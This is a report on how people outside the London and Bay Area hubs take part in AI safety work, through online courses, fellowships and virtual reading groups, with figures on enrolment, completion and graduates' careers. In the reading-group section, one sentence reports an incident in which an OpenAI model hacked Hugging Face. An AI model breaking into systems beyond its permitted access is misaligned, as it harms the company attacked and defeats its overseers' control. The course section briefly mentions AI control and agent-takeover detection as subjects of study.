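# Remote work and geographically distributed participation in AI safety research

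## What remote participation means in AI safety

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, someone misuses it, or governments and companies handle it badly. Technical work includes alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (working out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour) and evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities). Non-technical work covers policy, regulation and forecasting. Most researchers work for AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, non-profit research groups or universities. Some have no employer and live on grants or savings.

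Remote participation means taking part in AI safety research, or in the courses and discussions that lead to it, from outside the few cities where most of the jobs are.

### Hubs, remote researchers and independent researchers

A hub is a city or region where many AI safety organisations and researchers work near one another. The two main hubs are London and the San Francisco Bay Area, especially Berkeley and San Francisco. An organisation based in one hub may also open an office in the other. The UK's AI Security Institute has its headquarters in London, and its *Announcing our San Francisco office* gives three reasons for opening a second site: to hire more people, to work closely with its American counterpart and to have more contact with AI researchers. Policy work has its own centres in Washington and Brussels, because people who want to influence a government usually have to live near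 it.

In this report, a remote researcher is someone who does AI safety research while living outside a hub, with or without an employer. Remote researchers don't necessarily work from home or alone. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists the field's organisations with an estimate of the staff at each, including university groups of about ten people in Madison, Wisconsin, and in Beijing. A doctoral student in the Madison group sees colleagues every day and has a supervisor in the same building, but is still a remote researcher because the laboratories, most of the funders' advisers and most of the field's other employers are in other cities.

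An independent researcher does research without an employer or a university post. Remote and independent work overlap, but either can occur without the other, though people often confuse them. In mid-2026 Kairos, a small organisation that runs a research training programme called SPAR, advertised for a research manager on the Effective Altruism opportunities board, with the location given as "Remote". Someone who took that job in a town with no other AI safety organisation would work remotely but have a salary and a manager. *PSA*, a June 2026 post on how few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, includes in its list of those people some who are scattered across universities or working independently, "some of whom hang around Berkeley". An independent researcher who lives near Berkeley has no employer but can go to the same talks and lunches as people who have one.

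The distinction between working remotely and working independently matters when interpreting evidence on distance. An independent researcher in a small city may struggle because the city is small, or because they have no salary, mentor or computing power. Moving to Berkeley would solve only the first problem, while a remote job would solve only the second.

A distributed organisation has staff who work from many places and no office where most of them meet. A well-known example is EleutherAI, a research group that formed on the chat platform Discord in 2020 and has organised much of its work there since. A single remote vacancy is weak evidence that an employer is distributed, because an employer with a full office in London can also hire one person in Nairobi. That person's position differs from that of someone whose colleagues all work remotely too.

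### How large the field is, and where it is

In September 2025, McAleese estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, with about 600 in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work. McAleese's 2022 estimate was 300 and 100. The number of technical workers fitted an exponential curve with growth of 21% a year. Extrapolating at that rate gives between 700 and 800 technical workers at the end of 2026. One reader thought the curve was already flattening in 2025, but McAleese attributed this to the year being unfinished, with some of its new organisations still to appear.

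These numbers are rough. McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each one worked on safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley replied that the centre had about 18 technical staff working on safety, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. The list also overcounted in places. It gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 people, but a member of that centre guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

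The Berkeley researcher's more serious objection was that the method counts people at AI safety organisations rather than people doing AI safety research. McAleese agreed. The method misses a machine-learning professor who spends half the week on safety but never uses the label. Publications suggest that this group is large. Only about one in six of the AI safety papers accepted in 2026 at ICLR and ICML, two of the biggest machine-learning conferences, had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder.

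The gap is worse for remote participation than for the field as a whole. A count built from a list of organisations includes unaffiliated people only when they are prominent enough to have their own entry, and the technical list has just a handful of one-person entries. Someone who writes papers on a six-month grant in Bogotá, or on evenings and weekends in Warsaw, is almost certainly not among the 1,100. Nobody has a good figure for how many such people there are, so nobody can say with confidence what share of the field is remote.

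The total also depends on how the work is defined. *PSA* claims in its full title that "almost nobody" works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. A commenter who counted research on present-day models as alignment work put the number at "a few hundred people". Both may be describing much the same population, but the post excludes most evaluation, control and policy work, and the commenter includes a good deal of research that the post leaves out.

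The most direct figure on geographic concentration comes from job advertisements. In an older count of the AI safety and policy listings on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, 61 of 112 vacancies were in San Francisco and 16 were in London, together 69% of the total. The other 35 were either remote or in other places, so remote vacancies made up less than a third of the total and possibly far less. Advertisements are an imperfect guide to where people work, because fast-growing employers post more of them and some jobs never reach a public board.

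McAleese's list gives a similar impression. Its largest technical entries include the AI Security Institute (50 people), Anthropic (40), the evaluation group METR (31), Google DeepMind (30) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29). All five have their headquarters in the Bay Area or London, and together they account for 180 of the 604 technical workers in active organisations, or about 30%. Adding the many smaller groups in Berkeley and London would raise the share well above that.

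Interest in AI safety is spread much more widely than the jobs. Many of the field's recruits have come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Estimates place only 14.5 to 19.5% of its members in the Bay Area, London, Oxford and Cambridge combined, compared with 32% of its highly engaged members. Living in a hub may make people more engaged, or the most engaged people may move to hubs. Data on where members live at a single point in time can't show which explanation is right.

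### How the field came to have an online half

People discussed AI safety online before the field had any physical hubs. Around the turn of the century, the people who worried about machines more intelligent than humans were few and scattered, and they argued by email, first on the Extropians mailing list and then on SL4, a list started by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2000, Yudkowsky also co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It began in Atlanta and moved to California a few years later, an early example of the Bay Area's lasting pull on the field.

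LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of a blog Yudkowsky had shared with the economist Robin Hanson, opened in 2009. It gave AI safety a public archive where readers in any country could follow an argument from its first post and reply to it. In 2018 the team running LessWrong launched the Alignment Forum, a companion site for more technical work. By then people could read much of the field's thinking from home, but training was harder to get and usually required finding a sympathetic professor or travelling to a workshop.

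In 2020 the pandemic moved conferences, seminars and training programmes to video calls, and organisers found that some of them worked tolerably well that way. AI Safety Camp, which started in person in 2018, went on to run mainly online. In 2021 a group in Cambridge, England, began offering a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals to small discussion groups that met by video. BlueDot Impact, now a major provider of such courses, grew out of it.

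Most of today's field arrived after this shift. In McAleese's data, growth is slow from 2010 to 2020 and fast afterwards, and the estimated size of the technical field doubled between 2022 and 2025. The online courses may have helped, but the timing is weak evidence because philanthropic funding also grew greatly in the same years, and the release of ChatGPT convinced many people that the subject was urgent.

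Employment did not move online to the same degree. The organisations that grew fastest after 2020 opened offices, mostly in the two hubs. As a result, people can now enter the field from nearly anywhere, but most of the salaried jobs are in a few places.

### The stages a newcomer passes through

A typical newcomer learns the material, does a supervised research project, publishes something, looks for a grant or a job, and eventually forms lasting collaborations with other researchers. The order varies, since a doctoral student may have published before reading anything about AI safety, and an experienced engineer may go straight to a job. Some programmes are for people late in their careers. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026), a guide for people outside the usual academic and company hiring routes, includes an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for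 established technical leaders.

Learning depends less on location than any other stage, since the papers are mostly free and there are courses online. But the cleverhack guide warned in November 2026 that application windows are short and that many programmes starting that winter had already closed to applicants. Someone in Berkeley is more likely to hear about a deadline than someone in Lagos.

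Serious competition begins with supervised research. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Garg describes months of reading mentors' pages, "project after project", and applying to AI safety positions with mostly no success so far. Garg collected the projects offered by four programmes, MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, to see which kinds of research they were training people for. People outside a hub also have to consider location when choosing among such programmes, because some are wholly online and others expect participants to spend months in Berkeley or London.

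Publishing comes next, on the forums or at academic conferences. Anyone can submit work to either, but remote researchers may be less likely to have an experienced researcher criticise a draft before it goes out, or read the work at all afterwards.

The next stage is getting paid, through a grant or a salary. MATS Research, the organisation behind the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 and concluded that the field has too few senior researchers able to supervise junior ones. Organisations respond by hiring very selectively, and they have become more selective as AI automates research tasks. This could help or hurt remote candidates. An employer short of supervisors wants someone who can work without much guidance, and a person who has produced good research far from any hub has shown that ability. But such an employer also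 has strong reasons to avoid a bad hire, and the safest choice is often someone whom a trusted colleague has already seen at work. The 23 interviews, most of them presumably with people at hubs, are not enough to establish how often each consideration decides the outcome.

The final stage, lasting collaboration, is the hardest to observe from outside because it has no application form or list of people admitted. A researcher has reached it when others send them half-finished ideas for comment, propose joint papers and share news of work that is not yet public. Much of this can happen by message and video call, and often does between people who already know each other. It is less clear how strangers reach this stage without ever meeting in person.

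Distance from a hub could hurt a remote researcher at any of these stages. A programme might admit only people who can relocate, a draft might go unread, or the researcher might hear of a vacancy too late. A remote researcher deciding whether to move needs to know at which stages distance matters and how much, not just whether people at hubs do better on average.

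## Learning the field through online cohort courses

Someone who lives far from a hub can learn about AI safety from the same reading list as someone in Berkeley. They can also take an online cohort course, in which small groups read the same material on a fixed schedule and meet by video to discuss it with a facilitator. The reading is usually free to everyone, but the course adds deadlines and people to discuss it with. Some courses also introduce their graduates to employers. All of this is hard to find in a town with no other AI safety researchers, so a cohort course probably helps more there than in London.

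### BlueDot Impact and AGI Safety Fundamentals

BlueDot Impact, the largest provider, grew out of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the 2021 Cambridge course that began as reading groups at the university. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, designed the course's alignment curriculum. The organisers also ran a course on alternative proteins, and they founded BlueDot Impact in 2022 to concentrate on courses alone.

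BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes an early 2023 course with eight weeks of reading and discussion, followed by a four-week project. The course took about four hours a week, so students could keep their jobs or studies. BlueDot's current courses take about half as long, partly because the project is now separate. *AGI Strategy*, the course that most people take first, lasts 25 hours over five days or five weeks, and *Technical AI Safety* lasts 30 hours over six days or six weeks. Both are free. BlueDot also teaches AI governance and biosecurity.

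BlueDot Impact's enrolment grew from 400 participants in 2022 to 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and totalled more than 10,000 by late 2026, according to its *About us* page. These figures include biosecurity students.

### How a course runs

A student starts by filling in an application about their background and plans. BlueDot Impact has become much more selective since 2022, when it offered places to 342 of 450 applicants (76%). By March 2025, its alignment course accepted 28% and its governance course 47%. In *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* (April 2026), BlueDot reported rejecting more than half of the applicants to AGI Strategy. It has turned down people with impressive CVs who wrote three-word answers. It prefers applicants who are already doing something, such as applying for roles, going to events, building things or writing. Remote applicants can build and write anywhere,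 though events are easier to get to in a hub.

Applicants enter the hours when they are free, and BlueDot then tries to place each of them in a group of about eight people whose hours overlap. It runs many groups across time zones, so students don't all have to fit a single timetable. But BlueDot doesn't guarantee a match, and students in time zones with few other participants will have fewer groups to choose from.

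Each week of the part-time course, or each day of the intensive one, students spend two to three hours on reading and written exercises and then meet on Zoom for two hours. The technical course covers the main methods for making models safer and the problems with each. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Another is AI control, which is meant to prevent a model from doing damage even if its goals are bad. The AGI Strategy course covers the causes of AI progress, how it could lead to harm and what people might do about it.

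An August 2026 guide for BlueDot Impact by Chris Strahle, who facilitates biosecurity groups, describes how the discussions work. Two days before a session, Strahle reminds everyone to prepare and asks which exercise each person has picked, so that they don't all choose the same one. Students write their open questions in a shared document and spend the first few minutes commenting on each other's. They then split into breakout rooms to explain what they prepared, while Strahle moves silently from room to room and raises a virtual hand when anyone talks for more than a minute or two. Unprepared students now have to reschedule, because Strahle found that letting them sit in and listen disrupted the session and that they often came unprepared again the next time.

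According to the guide, students should also join from a laptop or desktop with a camera and a stable connection, somewhere they can speak openly. Those who can't should normally reschedule. These rules are reasonable for a discussion but harder to meet for someone who has frequent power cuts or can only get online with a phone.

Students can then apply for BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, another 25 hours of work with a one-hour check-in each week. An expert guides them towards a first piece of research or engineering they can show to others. BlueDot also introduces promising students to hiring managers and the heads of research fellowships, and its Slack workspace has job leads. Some graduates go on to remote mentored programmes such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp. Others apply to BlueDot for career-change grants, which it says range from $20,000 to $200,000.

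The newest of these next steps require travel. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* page advertises an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco, starting in February 2027, with flights, housing and food paid for. It also advertises a week there for people who want to found an organisation. BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. It still teaches its introductory courses online, but evidently thinks that people who have decided to work in the field full-time learn faster in the same building. Covering travel and living costs helps people who live elsewhere, but they still need a visa and two free months.

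### The Center for AI Safety's course and studying alone

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, offers *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* as a textbook and an online course. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, wrote the book, and five of its eight chapters cover safety engineering, complex systems, ethics, collective action problems and governance. The course first ran from July to October 2024. In *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, Edson (2025) invited political scientists to join the round that began in November 2025. That round was free and took about five hours a week for 13 weeks, or roughly 65 hours, more than twice as many as either BlueDot course.

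Students spend the last four weeks on a project. The Center for AI Safety's *Featured Projects* from 2025 show how varied the students are. One prizewinner studied a method for detecting when an attacker takes over a group of AI agents, and another looked at whether China might centralise its computing power by 2030.

Neither course teaches much programming. The standard material for that comes from ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which runs a four- to five-week bootcamp in London and publishes its exercises online for anyone to use. In the first main week, students build a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and look for the parts that produce particular behaviour. They then study reinforcement learning and model evaluations, and finish with a week-long research project. Students need to code well in Python and know some linear algebra,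 calculus and probability.

ARENA once offered live online teaching, in a virtual programme that ran alongside the London one during its third round in January 2024. The ninth round, in October and November 2026, was in person only and had about 30 places. Its organisers paid for travel, visas, housing and meals, but did not provide a stipend. People who work through the exercises at home can ask for help in a Slack group, but they don't get the teaching assistants, the daily pair programming or the conversations with researchers from the AI safety organisations in the same building. Four weeks of the bootcamp at 40 hours a week come to 160 hours, which would take someone with five free hours a week more than seven months.

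The choice depends mostly on a person's background and spare hours. Someone with a full-time job who wants to find out whether the field suits them can take AGI Strategy in five weeks. The Center for AI Safety's longer course is better for a social scientist or lawyer who wants to see how AI risk connects to their own discipline. A software engineer who already accepts the case for working on AI safety will probably get more from the technical course, followed by ARENA's exercises. Self-study is the only option for people whose hours change every week or whose internet connection can't support a video call. They can read BlueDot's materials and the Center's textbook for free, and a volunteer reading group can provide some of the company they would have had in a cohort.

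Employers' opinions also vary with the job. The careers charity 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how newcomers should build their skills, and they mentioned BlueDot's courses most often (*Survey results*). Several said that, except for technical research jobs, a talented person or one with one to three years of relevant experience could learn enough about AI from such a course or a fellowship to be hired. A remote operations manager or policy analyst may therefore need only a few weeks of study before applying, while an aspiring technical researcher will need much more.

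### How many students finish

The most detailed figures on completion come from BlueDot's own staff. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67% of participants attended the eighth discussion session, compared with 71% in the March round. Half submitted a project, up from 36% in March and 17% in early 2023. Judges rated 56% of the projects high quality, so 28% of all participants submitted a high-quality project.

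Attendance also fell less during the project phase than it had in March. Jones was unsure why, but thought it might be because BlueDot had kept students in the same group for this phase, given them templates and asked them to set weekly goals. BlueDot made these changes all at once, so it is unclear which helped, if any. Students said that the discussions gave them a reason to do the reading, and that during the project phase the sessions helped mainly by making them account for their progress. Dropout also harmed the students who stayed, because BlueDot merged or disbanded some of the shrinking groups, and they had to join new people or meet at a different time.

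Other courses lose students at a similar rate. AIS Collab Germany reported that about half of the participants in its 2023 and 2024 discussion groups stayed engaged to the end. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are* describes a stronger incentive used in a part-time, in-person course in Australia. Each student paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back after attending at least 10 of 14 sessions and completing a project. An online course could copy this, but a deposit of that size could deter students in poorer countries.

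All of these figures compare very well with those for massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join with a few clicks. In *The MOOC Pivot*, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) studied the MOOCs that Harvard and MIT ran on edX. Their data covered 565 runs of 261 courses between 2012 and 2018, according to Times Higher Education's *Online university courses for the masses fail to materialise*. Most learners did not return after their first year. Completion rates fell over the period, and a summary of the study on the blog Sandwalk (2020) put them below 10% throughout.

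But much of the gap between 10% and 50% comes from who is counted. A MOOC's completion rate includes everyone who enrolled, even people who only wanted to glance at the first lecture. BlueDot leaves out the applicants it rejected, many of whom presumably would have been less likely to finish. If a course accepts 40 of 100 applicants and 20 of them complete a project, its completion rate is 50%, but only 20% of the applicants finished. Even the full pool of applicants is more committed than the people who enrol in a MOOC, because every applicant has filled in a form about their plans. The two kinds of course also define finishing differently, since a BlueDot student can attend every discussion and never submit a project.

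Small groups may account for some of the rest. The seven other people in a discussion notice when someone is absent, but nobody is affected when a student skips a MOOC lecture. Harvard Gazette's *In intervention study, MOOCs don't make the grade* (2020) gives some indirect support for this. Researchers from Harvard, MIT, Stanford and other universities gave a quarter of a million edX students short surveys before their courses began, some of them designed to help students plan their study. The researchers expected medium to large improvements in completion and didn't get them. Brief prompts at the start of a course are evidently not enough to keep people coming. A group might be, but the experiment didn't test groups. To find out, BlueDot could take applicants who narrowly miss admission, assign half of them by lottery to a discussion group and the other half to the same reading alone, and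 compare how much each half completes.

### Where students live and the language they need

Online courses don't automatically reach people far from the established centres. In the MOOC data, nearly all the growth in participation came from the world's richest countries, even though the courses were free.

Early AI safety courses had a similar pattern. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, a report on an online machine-learning course for students, lists 62 participants by country. Of these, 32 were in the United States and 18 were in Britain, Canada, Australia or Ireland, so five mainly English-speaking countries accounted for 81% of the total. India had two participants, and the list includes no African or Latin American country.

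More recent courses have spread further. AI Safety Collab is a network of groups that run courses on a shared timetable. One of its rounds had 236 participants in more than 30 countries, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. A Russian-speaking group took part, and a Latin American group ran a course in the same format. BlueDot doesn't break down its yearly totals by country, so outsiders can't tell whether its growth has followed the newer pattern or the older one. It does have some students far from the hubs. *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, by someone who works on science and innovation in Nigeria, praises the course for treating advanced AI as a problem of incentives, coordination and weak institutions as well as a technical one.

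Organisers have found it easier to deal with time zones than with language. BlueDot has offered evening and weekend groups, and AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course* promised students they could switch sessions if their availability changed. Local teaching removes only part of the language barrier, because most of the research is in English. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, for example, runs its course in person but asks applicants for a good level of English. A student who reads English well but speaks it slowly will find a two-hour discussion harder than a textbook, particularly when a facilitator cuts people off after two minutes. Shared notes help because students can write their questions before the call.

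The content can also be far removed from a student's own situation. Jones reported that several people found the discussions prompted by the 2024 alignment course's governance session too focused on the United States, or thought Russia was too readily assumed to be a bad actor.

### How many graduates go on to work in the field

The main study of graduates' careers is BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment course impact*. BlueDot staff estimated from application forms that 18 of the 342 people offered places in 2022 (5%) had already been working on AI safety. They then searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for signs of AI safety work, and surveyed graduates in January 2024. They found 123 people (37%) working on AI safety roughly full-time.

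Of the 105 students who had entered the field, 85 had already wanted to work on AI safety when they applied and had some idea how to do so. BlueDot's staff thought the course had helped these people find good roles sooner. The other 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career in their applications, and BlueDot believed most of them would not have entered the field without the course. These 20 were about 6% of all the students. The whole course cost about £150,000, which is roughly £440 per student, or £7,500 for each of the 20.

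The 6% figure is much more informative than the 37%, but it still depends on BlueDot's staff guessing what 20 people would have done otherwise, based partly on what those people told BlueDot itself. The study has no comparison group. BlueDot could have looked up the 108 applicants it turned down, and if many of them had also found AI safety jobs, the course would look less important. However, the 37% is a share of everyone offered a place, including those who soon stopped attending, so the rate among people who finished may well be higher.

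The 2022 results are also a poor guide to today's students, because the 2022 course was longer and its students were joining a tiny field just before it grew rapidly. BlueDot's more recent claims are harder to check. In 2025, BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* reported that around 1,000 of 5,000 graduates were in "high-impact jobs". McAleese's count for the same year found only about 1,100 people in the entire field, so either that count missed many people or BlueDot included many jobs outside AI safety. The second explanation is at least partly true, because the 5,000 included biosecurity students.

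BlueDot Impact now claims on its website that 25% of graduates find impactful roles within six months, but it doesn't explain how it got that figure. If the rate held for all 10,000 graduates, that would be about 2,500 people. In an October 2026 BlueDot podcast, chief executive Dewi Erwan estimated that two to three thousand people worldwide were working full-time on making AI go well. BlueDot's graduates can't plausibly make up nearly all of them, so the 25% may cover only recent students or include roles that Erwan wouldn't count.

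None of these figures shows where the graduates live. A student in Jakarta who took the 2022 course would count as a success whether they moved to London for a job or found a remote one and stayed. That difference matters to someone deciding whether they can have a career without moving.

### More graduates than openings

Critics argue that the courses prepare far more people than the field can hire. McAleese estimates that the field grew by an average of just over 230 people a year between 2022 and 2025. BlueDot trained 3,500 people in 2024 alone, or about 15 for each new position. The true ratio is less extreme, since the estimates omit some researchers, existing jobs also fall vacant, and many students never meant to change careers. But the figures would have to be very far off for there to be as many openings as graduates.

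BlueDot Impact acknowledges in *A BlueDot incubator v1* that more talented people want to work on AI safety than existing organisations can absorb. It therefore helps graduates found new organisations, with up to $200,000 in funding for those who come through its week in San Francisco. In *Startup studio*, BlueDot also argues that the field is much too small and calls for it to grow from about 2,000 full-time workers to 100,000 by 2030. Even if the world needs that many people, a graduate looking for work next month still needs an employer with money to pay them.

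Employers struggle to fill some vacancies, but few of these are for beginners. BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* is based on conversations with more than ten hiring managers, who wanted people able to lead work independently from the start. They accepted a record in another field if the person had thought seriously about AI risk. An engineer with ten years' experience may therefore need only the 30 hours of context that a course provides. A recent graduate also needs experience, which a cohort course can't supply. Many people in that position next apply for mentored research, where they face another round of selection.

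This also affects how much good the courses do. If a graduate takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, the field gains very little, even though BlueDot counts the graduate as a success in its figures. The gain is larger when the graduate does something nobody else would have done, such as starting a project or bringing a rare skill. The leaders who answered the 80,000 Hours survey had trouble finding Mandarin speakers and Europeans who knew about AI, and many such people live outside the main hubs.

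A student risks little by taking a free course of 25 or 30 hours, but giving up a salary in the expectation that a job will follow is much riskier, especially outside a hub, where there may be no other AI safety employer to apply to.

### One curriculum for many newcomers

BlueDot Impact's view of the field now reaches a large share of newcomers, including many who never apply to its courses. By about the end of 2023, it estimated that more than 100 local groups were using its curricula for their own courses. If the reading list neglects a line of research or gives a weak argument too much credit, students in dozens of countries will start with the same blind spot. People in Berkeley can correct this over lunch with researchers who disagree, but a remote student may not meet such a researcher for months.

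BlueDot doesn't try to be neutral. AGI Strategy is about advanced AI, and BlueDot sends people mainly interested in algorithmic bias or fairness to other courses. Jones counted it as a failure of the 2024 alignment course when students didn't grasp the importance of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which kinds of safety work BlueDot thought they should want to do. This is natural for a charity that hopes to recruit people for a cause, but students should realise they are hearing a case for a position as well as an introduction to a subject. Even some people who accepted that case had doubts about the content. One facilitator suggested that the techniques in the 2024 course didn't help students address the fundamental problems of alignment.

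BlueDot has since broadened its teaching. Before redesigning its courses in 2025, it interviewed more than 50 experts, whose preferred strategies ranged from strict government control of AI development to spreading the technology widely and making society more resilient. The syllabus for its *AGI Strategy* course now covers several strategies. It also has a part on objections, but this comes in the fourth of five units, after a whole unit on the ways AI could cause harm.

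Organisers of local courses similarly complain that colleagues and funders ask why they don't just send people to BlueDot. Erwan has sided with the organisers and said that a serious rival would push BlueDot to improve. Alternatives include the Center for AI Safety's course, which uses its own textbook, and CeSIA's free materials, which AI Safety Collab used with more than 300 students in the second quarter of 2025. These courses differ in emphasis, but their writers all already believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so a student who wants the best case against that belief will have to look elsewhere.

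## Joining or running a virtual reading group

A reading group, whose members meet regularly to discuss a paper, can continue for years and take up research soon after it comes out, whereas a cohort course ends after a few weeks and some of its reading may be a year old. The AI Safety Evals Reading Group, a weekly online group that anyone can sign up for, scheduled a paper released on 16 July 2026 for its session on 11 August. The week before that session, members discussed an incident in which an OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

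A group can also stay on one question for as long as its members are interested. In February and March 2026, the evals group spent four consecutive weeks on how to measure what AI agents can do. One session covered both METR's study of the length of tasks AI systems can complete and a critique of that study, presented by the critic. Sessions like this can let a remote student hear the other side of a debate after hearing only one side in a course.

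The same people also keep coming back. By early August 2026, the evals group had held 61 sessions with 35 different presenters, five of whom had led 27 of the sessions. One of the five, Morgan Sinclaire, began presenting other researchers' papers in May 2025 and presented a paper as its author in April 2026. The group may not have influenced that paper, but Sinclaire could discuss it with people who had been attending for months.

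### Some online groups and their histories

One of the oldest virtual AI safety reading groups is the AISafety.com Reading Group, hosted by Søren Elverlin. It was already meeting weekly in early 2017, when a LessWrong post, *AI Safety Reading Group*, invited newcomers and promised slides and a summary for anyone who hadn't read the paper. The format had barely changed by September 2025, according to *AISafety.com Reading Group session 327*. People chat and introduce themselves, the host summarises the paper for about half an hour, and everyone discusses it and chooses the next one. The group has moved from Skype to Gathertown, where people walk avatars around a virtual building. It has also switched between weekly and fortnightly meetings, and AISafety.com's directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, listed it as fortnightly in 2026. According to a later post about the group, its guests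 have included researchers such as Paul Christiano and Eric Drexler.

A much smaller group ran from June 2022 to February 2024 at metauni, a volunteer "university" that meets inside the game platform Roblox. Farrugia-Roberts ran it with Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and reports in *AI Safety Reading Group at metauni* that three to five people came each week. Murfet also led a metauni seminar on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that uses geometry to study how models such as neural networks learn. That seminar was still on metauni's schedule in May 2025, when most other metauni seminars had stopped.

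Daniel Murfet had been reading the main textbook on singular learning theory with a few students and saw no connection to AI safety. In *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), he says that a stranger, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, emailed to ask what the theory could contribute to alignment. Murfet missed the first email and replied to the second that he didn't think the theory was useful for that. But he kept reading about alignment, and by mid-2023 he had outlined how the theory might help explain how structure develops inside a neural network during training. Others turned these ideas into a research agenda, and the research organisation Timaeus grew out of this work.

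It is uncertain how much credit the reading group deserves. Farrugia-Roberts believes it had a sizable effect on his own career and probably on Murfet's, but he wrote this while applying for retrospective funding. He was also Murfet's former master's student, and Murfet told Filan that he had talked about alignment with him more than with anyone else nearby. The two might well have had those conversations without a weekly meeting in Roblox. Still, a group of four can matter a lot if its members go on to do research, so low attendance alone is a poor reason to close one.

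The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars are closer to a lecture series. Orpheus Lummis, who founded the Canadian non-profit Horizon Omega, started them in April 2024 for people who want mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do, instead of relying only on tests. *Speaker recommendations for the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (Lummis, 2025) describes monthly one-hour sessions, split evenly between talk and discussion. Speakers have included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2026*, a crowdfunding page on Manifund, reports a live audience of 15 to 25 and 80 to 200 views of each recording within 90 days. A scientist quoted there, who had moved into AI safety from another field, called the seminars a crucial chance to meet people and become visible by presenting. That benefit goes mainly to speakers. Listeners keep up with current research, but because the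 speaker changes every month, they make few lasting contacts.

An unconference, where the participants propose and run the sessions themselves, packs more meetings into a few days. Horizon Omega and AI Safety Camp ran the Virtual AI Safety Unconference in May 2024, with 40 sessions over four days. According to Horizon Omega's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective*, 400 people registered, about 145 joined the chat server and 60 to 100 took part in sessions. Only 19 answered the survey afterwards. About 12 thought the event somewhat better than what they would otherwise have done, two called it a game changer and one called it a waste of time. Respondents reported an average of 1.8 new contacts they expected to keep. The people who answered probably enjoyed the event more than the rest did, so these figures are likely to overstate its value.

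Horizon Omega planned another online edition for 2025, but its *HΩ 2025 Review* lists only an unfunded hybrid successor intended for 2026. AI Safety Camp has meanwhile run a simpler version, the *MAISU 2026 Minimal AI Safety Unconference*, held online in April 2026. Anyone could add a session to the schedule, and hosts chose their own time and video platform. Horizon Omega had built its own scheduling and matchmaking software in 2024, but admitted that the matchmaking was weak because the registration form hadn't asked for enough information.

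### How to run one

It helps to choose a subject narrow enough that members will want to read most of the papers. Choosing the next paper at each meeting, as the AISafety.com group does, keeps people involved but gives them only a week or two to prepare. A fixed list allows more planning. *Mechanism Design for AI Safety Reading Group Curriculum* lists twelve weeks of papers on using rules and incentives to make AI safer, with the organiser's notes on how the papers worked for the group. The organiser put an especially long paper in the first week, when members had the most time to read, and regretted including another because it added little.

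Whoever suggests a paper should also suggest questions about it. Data Ethics Club, a fortnightly online group run from the University of Bristol, asks for three questions with each suggestion (Di Cara, Zelenka and colleagues, *Data Ethics Club*, 2022). If members often arrive without having read the paper, the group can read it together. *Advanced Reading Group*, a template for student groups, sets aside about 45 minutes of a 90-minute meeting for silent reading.

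The right size depends on how much members want to talk. In half an hour of discussion, six people get five minutes each, while 20 get a minute and a half. Larger groups can split into breakout rooms.

Meetings can be weekly if plenty of people are willing to present. Bottanelli, Cadot and colleagues, who had just started four online seminar series in cell biology, recommend a fortnightly or monthly schedule if speakers are hard to find (*Science during lockdown*, 2020). They also advise against sessions longer than an hour on a working day.

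The host can present at first, but members should soon take turns. Authors are often willing to present too. None of the evals group's first 17 sessions had a presenter listed as an author of the paper, but 15 of the next 44 did. Inviting an author takes one email, and it is an unusually easy way for a remote researcher to meet them. Two people who disagree can also present together. For *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, Elverlin prepared a joint presentation with a critic of the book under discussion, after both had put effort into understanding the other's view.

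Recording helps people who can't attend, but it may make attendees more careful about what they say. An international online club for ketamine researchers dealt with this by recording only part of each meeting. According to *Preliminary Evaluation of a Web-Based International Journal Club for Ketamine in Psychiatric Disorders*, an author presented for 20 minutes and took questions for 15. The organisers then stopped recording, and everyone turned on their cameras for 25 minutes of open discussion. Similarly, the AISafety.com group publishes the host's summary on YouTube. Speakers with unpublished results may want a recording to stay up for only a few days, or may not want one at all.

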